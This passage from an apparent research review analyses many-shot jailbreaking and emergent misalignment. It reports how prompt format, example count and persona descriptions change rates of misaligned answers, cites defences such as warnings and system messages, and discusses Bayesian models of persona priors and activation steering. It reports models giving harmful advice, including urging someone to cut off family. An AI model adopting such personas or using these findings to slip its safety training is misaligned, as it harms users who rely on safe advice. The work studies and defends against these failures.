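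When the advice appeared as answers, it raised the rate of misaligned responses by about 30 percentage points. When it appeared as documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap barely shrank when the researchers left out every question related to money, physical risk, medicine or illegality. On the remaining 35 questions, the rates for financial advice were 28.6% as answers and 1.1% as documents. In a related test, the model advised a lonely person who had moved abroad to cut off all contact with friends and family at home, which a pattern limited to financial advice would not produce.

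The table shows the results of presenting one set of financial advice in different ways.

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with space for the next answer | 37.5% |
| Log of the assistant's earlier answers | 3.9% |
| Questions and answers labeled as cases involving other people | 0.8% |
| Questions and answers labeled as bad examples | 0.0% |
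| Excerpts from documents | 0.0% |

If only the number of harmful answers mattered, every row would show the same effect. The persona explanation fits the labeled versions, because their labels indicate that the answers are not how this assistant behaves. It fits the log less well, because the log attributes the answers to the assistant but had little effect. Real conversation histories with harmful assistant turns also had little effect, with rates of at most 4.8%, while the question-and-answer format produced rates above 50% on the same questions. A record of past misbehavior is apparently not enough to make Gemini continue the behavior without a sign that it should.

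An explicit request to continue in the same style can provide that sign. To control for length, Liu and colleagues wrote safe excerpts whose word counts were within two of the harmful ones. With the request, 54.3% of responses were misaligned after harmful financial excerpts, and none were after safe ones. Neither the length nor the request could have caused the misbehavior without the harmful content. The researchers point out that ordinary instruction following would also produce this result, since a model that continues harmful text will produce harmful text.

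In the financial version, describing a misaligned persona without giving any examples produced misaligned responses 69% of the time, compared with 41% for the examples. A persona can therefore be enough to cause general misbehavior. This makes it more plausible that the examples work by suggesting a persona, but doesn't prove it.

The effect varies greatly between models. For financial advice, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned responses 10.9% of the time after examples and never after documents. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, but with only 32 responses per condition, the tests could easily have missed a rate of a few percent. Several open Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused or became incoherent, and showed no consistent difference between examples and documents, even with 128 examples.

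More examples did not make Gemini worse, as the rates of misaligned responses show.

| Examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

In the financial results, the rate fell as the prompts got longer. This contradicts both the length explanation and the idea that examples simply add up as evidence for a reckless persona, since either should make the rate rise. Refusals also became more common in the longer prompts, as they would if a long run of bad advice made the model suspect that someone had made up the examples. But these results all come from one set of examples, so the decline could depend on which ones the longer prompts added.

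Evidence from fine-tuned models suggests that they do not completely change persona. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on narrow harmful data and tested them on 822 varied prompts. They used the original model's activations to measure how far each prompt was from the training data. Prompts farther from the training data drew less harmful responses, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models instructed to play an evil persona showed no such trend. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment spreads predictably from the training data and is not a switch to an evil character.

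Li and colleagues' choice of prompts partly determines the result of this comparison. They kept only prompts to which a small Qwen model with an evil persona had already given harmful answers, so models instructed to be evil were likely to score high on all of them, whatever the distance. The correlation also seems to come from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hide much of the variation between individual prompts.

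The effects of in-context examples may also generalize differently from those of fine-tuning. In the Gemini experiment, leaving out the questions closest in subject to the examples hardly changed the rate, which looks more like the results for the instructed persona than those for the fine-tuned models. But subject is a much cruder measure of closeness than distance in activations. Applying the distance test to many-shot prompts would allow a direct comparison of the narrow-pattern and persona explanations.

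### Shifts during ordinary reading and conversation

A prompt can change a model's answers even if it contains no examples of an assistant misbehaving. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, had them complete a task, and asked again. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides of a moral or safety question. In the persuasion task, one model tried to convince the other over ten rounds. The reading and research tasks involved political texts and figures, and nobody tried to persuade the model. The table shows how often the stated view changed.

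| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The first two columns can't be compared directly with the last two because the questions were different. Some of the smaller changes may be ordinary variation, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Still, the larger shifts show that a model's stated views can change without a jailbreak. Its choices also changed when it had to pick a tool or action that implied a political or moral position.

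Length alone doesn't explain the political shifts, because the models consistently moved toward the politics of the text they had read. For two conservative works, the shift generally grew as the researchers increased the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but for two progressive works it usually came early or not at all. Most of the models leaned progressive at the start, so they had more room to move in the conservative direction.

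To check whether specific arguments were responsible, Geng and colleagues also masked the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each survey question. After conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its answer 83% to 90% of the time on the questions in this test, about as often as with nothing masked. The researchers conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than its statements on the topic. However, at an average of 20 words per sentence, an 80,000-word text has about 4,000 sentences, so masking 200 would remove only 5% of it. The rest could still contain many relevant arguments or make the author's politics obvious.

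These results extend the persona explanation only tentatively. A model may adopt an author's outlook as it would a character's, but it may instead be persuaded by the arguments. Most of the views in the study were also ones that models readily express, not behaviors that post-training had made rare. In the Gemini experiment, harmful advice presented as documents had almost no effect on answers to unrelated questions, so documents may change a model's answers on the issues they discuss without changing its general character.

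### Refusals and warnings as counter-evidence

Anil and colleagues put 20 refusals before 205 harmful examples, which cut the rate of harmful answers only from 61% to 54%, even though examples of good behavior should be evidence against a misbehaving persona. Their written warning cut the rate to 2%. The paper describes the test questions as being about deception in one place and as coming from all the harm categories in another. The second description is more likely to be right, because 61% is close to the 59% average of the four categories in the original experiment.

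The number of examples roughly accounts for the effect of the refusals. If each refusal canceled one harmful example, the prompt would be equivalent to one with 185 harmful examples. In the original experiment, the average rate was 46% after 128 examples and 59% after 205, and interpolating gives about 56% after 185. The predicted drop is about three points, compared with a measured drop of seven.

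Counting examples can't explain the effect of the warning. Claude 2.0's average rate was about 2% after 16 examples without a warning, and about the same after 205 examples with one. If the model were only counting, the warning's two short passages would have to count as much as about 190 refusals.

A Bayesian model can explain the result if the warning makes each harmful example weaker evidence of a misbehaving persona. Suppose the prior odds of that persona are 1 to 1,000 and the warning reduces the likelihood ratio per example from 2 to 1.03. Reaching even odds then takes about 234 examples instead of 10, so 205 are no longer enough.

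The warning also rules out the simplest length explanation, because it worked despite making the prompt slightly longer. A weaker version could still be true, in which a long prompt makes the model less likely to apply its safety training until a reminder appears. Position probably matters, since half of the warning came just before the answer, while the refusals were far from it. The 2026 defense that placed one example of safe behavior at the end of the prompt also worked well.

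Position is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues added a system message telling Gemini to treat the examples as untrusted evidence, and left the user's message unchanged. System messages normally come first, so Gemini probably read this instruction before the examples. In four tests of 105 responses each, the rate of misaligned responses fell from between 40% and 56% to zero. The message may have changed how the model interpreted the examples, or it may have worked because models give priority to system instructions. The researchers did not test attacks designed to overcome it.

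A warning could also work by lowering the prior on misbehavior instead of weakening the effect of each example. In Anil and colleagues' experiment, the warning kept the rate of harmful answers low at every length up to 205 examples, but either change could produce that result. Distinguishing the two would require measurements of negative log-likelihood or longer prompts.

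## What the number of examples reveals about the prior

Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model. The old version starts to give callous answers after 20 examples, and the new one only after 60. The developer may conclude that the new version has a higher prior concentration, meaning that post-training put more of the new version's starting probability on the assistant persona.

That conclusion depends on several assumptions, none of which can be confirmed from the two counts alone. Each example has to shift the odds by the same amount in the old and new versions, and both versions have to approach the same ceiling. The examples also have to work as evidence about the assistant's character, and callousness has to be representative of everything the assistant persona excludes.

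### The same count from very different priors

Because the crossover number is the log prior odds against a behavior divided by the learning speed, it stays the same if both of them double. The formula of Arora and colleagues shows how much this can hide. Suppose that in two models, A and B, the misbehaving persona gives the callous answer 90% of the time (P+ = 0.9) and the assistant persona gives it 10% of the time (P− = 0.1). Model A has a prior of 1 in 1,000 on the misbehaving persona and an efficiency coefficient k of 0.05. Model B has a prior of 1 in 1,000,000 and a k of 0.1. Their crossover numbers are

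A: ln(1,000) / (0.05 × ln 9) = 6.9 / 0.11 ≈ 63

B: ln(1,000,000) / (0.1 × ln 9) = 13.8 / 0.22 ≈ 63

| Examples | Callous answers, model A | Callous answers, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.08% | 10.00% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 10.0% |
| 40 | 16.0% | 10.5% |
| 63 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 79% | 88% |
| 100 | 89% | 90% |

Without examples, a researcher would need to sample more than a million answers from each model to tell the models apart reliably. With 40 examples, about 300 answers from each would be enough. Reading the token probabilities directly avoids the sampling error, but without examples the models differ by only 0.08 percentage points, and a small change in the wording of the questions could easily have a larger effect.

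Only the steepness of the curve distinguishes the two models. Around the crossover, each example adds about 2.2 percentage points in model A and 4.4 in model B. A researcher can use the steepness to work out the learning speed, then multiply that by the crossover number to get the log prior odds. A small error in the learning speed causes a much larger one in the estimated prior. Overestimating model B's learning speed by 10% changes the estimated prior from 1 in a million to about 1 in 4 million.

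The estimate also depends on whether later examples count for less, as they do in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. With their discount a, the log prior odds against the behavior are

(learning speed at the crossover) × N* / (1 − a)

With a = 0.5, the result is twice as large as without a discount, so model A's crossover number and steepness would imply a prior of about 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Model A's curves with and without the discount differ by less than two percentage points at every prompt length. Real measurements are rarely precise enough to distinguish them, so an absolute prior estimated from a shot curve could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

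The difference in the prior between two versions of a model is easier to measure. If both versions learn equally fast and discount later examples equally, subtracting one version's log odds from the other's cancels the evidence from the n examples. This leaves the difference in log prior odds, which should be the same at every prompt length. A constant difference of 6.9, for instance, would mean that the new version's prior odds are about a thousand times smaller.

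The same subtraction can show that two models learn at different speeds. The gap between models A and B shrinks from 4.7 at 20 examples to 2.5 at 40 and disappears at 63. Before calculating these gaps, a researcher has to correct the measured rates for the ceiling and for the assistant persona's own occasional callous answers, which account for nearly all of the measured rate in both models at 20 examples.

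A lower ceiling can make a prior look smaller than it is. Suppose a third model has model A's prior and learning speed, but its misbehaving persona gives the callous answer only 60% of the time. The two personas are still equally likely after 63 examples, but the rate of callous answers doesn't reach 50% until about 76, when the misbehaving persona is four times as likely as the assistant. A researcher who took 76 as the crossover number would put the prior at about 1 in 4,000. With a ceiling of 45%, the rate would never reach 50%, and the prior could seem to be zero. If the fitted ceiling of 0.39 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HarmBench is accurate, it would lead to the same mistake of taking the prior to be zero.

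### What the examples are evidence of

Some evidence suggests that reading a character's words moves a model away from its assistant persona. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to answer as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant when asked what it thinks about when it looks at the stars. G. then replaced the role instruction with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant and measured how surprising each token of the same answers was. Over the first 20 tokens, the average surprise was two to three times as high as with the original role instruction, but the difference had narrowed by the 80th token.

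G. cautiously interprets the narrowing as a Bayesian shift from the assistant to the role. Simple adaptation to vocabulary could also cause it, since a model should assign a higher probability to a fifth nautical phrase than to the first, whether or not it infers that the speaker is a pirate. The model also plays these roles on request, and post-training had not suppressed them. Still, a few dozen tokens of pirate talk had a clear effect, while a one-word answer to a personality question carries much less information about who is speaking. Part of any crossover number therefore reflects how recognizable the examples are.

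Prompts can also bring back a behavior without giving evidence for it. Zou and colleagues (2023) used automated optimization to find meaningless strings of text that make models comply with harmful requests. *The persona selection model* suggests that such a string probably exploits a flaw in the network rather than acting as evidence that the assistant is compliant. If long lists of examples work partly through a similar flaw, or simply through their length, the crossover number depends on that weakness as well as on the prior.

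Even if the examples work as evidence, they may be evidence for an assistant that stays consistent with its earlier answers in the conversation, rather than for a malicious one. In ordinary safety training, the earlier answers are good, so a consistent assistant would behave identically to one that always behaves well, and the training can't make one less likely relative to the other. After 200 bad answers, only the consistent assistant would misbehave. A many-shot prompt might therefore bring out this assistant, which could have a fairly high prior even in a model that gives almost no weight to a callous one.

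This possibility would help explain why a few hundred examples can outweigh so much training. Training conversations may count as evidence too. If each of a million conversations halved the odds of misbehavior and each example in the prompt doubled them, a jailbreak would need a million examples. Jailbreaks need far fewer, so either a training conversation counts for much less than an example in the prompt, or the training barely counted against the persona that the prompt brings out. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning fits the second explanation. They trained on prompts in which the two kinds of assistant would behave differently, and the examples then lost nearly all their effect.

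### One behavior and the whole persona

The crossover number depends on the probability of the assistant persona relative to one alternative, but the concentration of the prior depends on all the alternatives. Suppose model C starts with 99% of its probability on the assistant, one part in a million on a callous character, and the rest on harmless characters such as poets. Model D starts with 99.99% on the assistant and the remaining 0.01% on the callous character. If each example doubles the odds of the callous character relative to the assistant, callous answers take over after about 20 examples in model C but only 13 in model D, even though model D's prior is more concentrated.

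A safety team may care more about the callous character than about the poets, and the example count is more useful for that purpose. To estimate prior concentration itself, researchers would have to test many characters, including harmless ones. They would also have to account for differences in learning speed, which probably explain why Llama 3.1 8B takes longer to adopt narcissism than psychopathy.

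*The persona selection model* describes the assistant as a distribution over versions, so it may not be a single persona. One version could be strict about weapons and careless about insults. In that case, it could take many examples to bring back answers about weapons but only a few to bring back insults. Both counts would be correct, and no single number would describe how firmly the model holds to its persona.

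### Whether a returning behavior was there all along

When in-context examples bring back a suppressed behavior, they may be teaching it again. Arora and colleagues instead take its return as evidence that instruction tuning left the model's knowledge of the behavior intact. But in the swapped-label experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B learned a labeling scheme that was unlikely to be in its pretraining text, and the same Bayesian formula fit the results. So neither the return of a behavior nor an S-shaped curve can prove that the model had the behavior stored.

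The model needed more examples for the swapped labels than for the personas, perhaps because recalling a character is quicker than learning a rule. But the comparison is weak, because the label task had three possible answers and the persona task only two.

A new rule might even explain the persona results. Half of the persona questions called for "yes" and half for "no", so a model couldn't succeed by always giving the same answer, but it could by reversing its usual answers. This rule swaps only two labels, so it is probably easier to learn than a rearrangement of three. A model that followed it would look psychopathic on the test without representing a psychopath.

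To check whether the model is just reversing its usual answers, researchers could follow the callous examples with neutral questions, such as whether Paris is in France. A model playing a callous character should still say yes, while a model that reverses its answers should say no. Researchers could also replace the callous examples with reversed answers to neutral questions and count how many the model needs before it follows the pattern. If callous answers return after 10 examples but reversed facts take 60, learning to reverse answers can't explain the callous ones.

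A more decisive control would be to pretrain two copies of a model, one of them on data with all text about the behavior removed, and give both the same post-training. If both copies then need the same number of examples, they are learning the behavior from the prompt. If the copy trained on the full data needs far fewer, it is using something it learned in pretraining. Xie and colleagues ran a simple version of this experiment, in which small networks couldn't learn concepts absent from their training text. With a large model, the experiment would be expensive, and filtering would probably miss some of the relevant text.

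Evidence from inside the networks favors recall, at least for character traits. *The persona selection model* cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in models' activations that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy. Further training, instructions and examples in the prompt all shifted activations along these directions. The paper also cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who studied a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. They found that an internal feature that strongly controlled the misbehavior was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

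*The persona selection model* points out a possible bias in such evidence. Representations that a model carries over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it forms later, so researchers may find them more often.

### Activation steering as a second probe

Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations, is another way to probe the prior. To find the direction for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues gave a model questions paired with the persona's answers, and the same questions paired with the opposite answers. They subtracted the average activations for the opposite answers from the average for the persona's answers. They then multiplied this difference by a strength m and added it to the activations at the layer where it worked best. Because half of the persona's answers were "yes" and half were "no", the steering couldn't work just by making "yes"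 more likely.

With s for the model's sensitivity to steering, their full formula is

log odds = s·m + b + g N^(1−a)

Here b is again the log prior odds, and the last term is the evidence from N examples. Steering acts like a change in b, so the crossover number becomes

N*(m) = (−(s·m + b) / g)^(1/(1−a))

With prior odds of 1 to 1,000, g = 1 and a = 0.5, the crossover comes at about 48 examples without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers it to 24, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 79.

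Steering doesn't solve the problem of models A and B. If s, b and g all double, every crossover number stays the same at every steering strength. A complete map of crossover numbers therefore gives only the ratios between s, b and g, and researchers still need the steepness of the curves to estimate the prior. The steering strength that makes a persona as likely as the default without any examples is also only a ratio, −b/s, so a model can seem firmly attached to its assistant persona just because the researchers found a poor steering direction for the other persona.

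Steering is more useful for comparing versions of a model. If a round of post-training changes only the prior, steering the old version away from the behavior should reproduce the new version's shot curve. If no steering strength reproduces it, the training probably changed the learning speed or the ceiling too.

The method fails when steering is too strong, and it doesn't work on every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was regular for strengths between about −3 and 3 for the malign traits, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. In phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the personas nonlinearly or hardly at all, or that their method may have missed the right direction. A model's failure to respond to steering is therefore not evidence of a strong prior.

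One of their side experiments suggests that steering and examples may work through different internal processes, even though their effects add up in the model's answers. They computed new steering directions from prompts that already contained examples. Once rescaled to equal length, the new directions had less effect than the original, which surprised them. The direction also changed abruptly once the prompt contained one example.

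### Other measures of how firmly the persona holds

Several recent measures also seem to describe the strength of the assistant persona, but they correspond to different parts of the Bayesian account.

| Measure | Closest Bayesian quantity |
|---|---|
| Crossover number | Log prior odds divided by learning speed |
| Steering strength needed for even odds | Log prior odds divided by sensitivity to steering |
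| Position on the Assistant Axis | Weight of the assistant persona after the prompt so far |
| Claims of authorship | How easily the model can tell two personas apart |
| Output entropy on the model's own text | Uncertainty about wording once the persona is clear |

Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's default character from its other roles, to track models during simulated conversations. Models stayed close to the default when users asked for help with code or writing, and drifted from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

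If a model steadily accumulated evidence, earlier messages should matter a great deal too, which doesn't quite fit this result. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the latest message depends on the earlier conversation, so the result doesn't rule out accumulation. But it suggests that the axis mostly measures what the model is doing at the moment, and a model can be far from its default even if its prior on that default wasn't weak.

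Distance from the default is also only a rough guide to harm. When Lu and colleagues had models play different roles and asked them harmful questions, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave harmful answers more often. Still, the axis influences behavior. When the researchers prevented activations from moving too far from the assistant's end, harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and overall performance on tests of ability did not drop.

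They tested conversations and role instructions, not long lists of examples. Measuring the model's position on the axis after 0, 10, 50 and 100 callous examples would be a useful addition to a shot curve. If the callous answers returned while the model stayed at the assistant's end of the axis, it would probably be following a narrow pattern rather than playing another character.

G. had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct summarize 30 news articles in the voice of each of 22 personas, then asked the model, in its default persona, whether it had written the summaries. In an initial test with ten personas, the model gave an average probability of 89% to having written the librarian's summaries and 5% to having written the pirate's. Across all 22 personas, the farther a persona's activations were from the assistant's, the less likely the model was to claim that persona's summaries (a correlation of −0.88).

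The same distance also correlated at 0.73 with how much better a persona predicted its own text than the assistant predicted that text. This difference is the log likelihood ratio, which determines how much evidence an example provides. Distance from the assistant may therefore be a better indicator of learning speed than of the prior. If a pirate and a librarian had the same prior, the pirate should take fewer examples to bring out, even though it is farther from the default.

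A simple Bayesian judge would compare how well its own persona and the actual writer's persona predict the text. That comparison failed to explain the model's judgments when it played a distinctive character such as a pirate or a dragon. Comparing the character's predictions with the assistant's worked better, and few of the 22 other personas that G. tried in the assistant's place worked as well. G. suggests that the assistant serves as the model's standard alternative when it plays another role, but did not test this directly. Such a role would give the assistant a special status, but it wouldn't show how large the assistant's prior is.

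G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and close to zero when it is nearly certain of one. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 nats. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. The model was also more certain when it read its own answers than other models' answers to the same questions. Its base version showed almost no such difference. Among the personas they tested, entropy was lowest when the default assistant read its own text.

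Such low entropy in the middle of a reply doesn't show that nearly all of the model's prior probability is on the assistant persona, because the text so far has already made the persona clear. Entropy is also insensitive to rare alternatives. If the prior odds of another persona are 1 to 1,000, uncertainty about which persona is speaking is only 0.008 nats, and at 1 to 1,000,000 it is practically zero. Many-shot prompts can distinguish these two priors because they keep adding evidence for the rare persona until it becomes visible.

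G. and Lindsey tracked the effect through the post-training of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was more certain about its own text than about other models' text, but only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. Preference optimization extended the effect to text in the user's turn and text without role tags, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Measuring shot curves for the same public checkpoints would show whether the prior on suppressed behaviors falls at the same stages.

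The two measures may well conflict. The entropy effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, which might suggest that larger models have a more firmly established assistant persona. Yet Llama 3.1 70B adopted malign personas after fewer examples than the 8-billion-parameter version did. Both results could have the same cause, because a model that is better at inferring who is writing should recognize its own text more easily and need fewer examples to pick up a new character.
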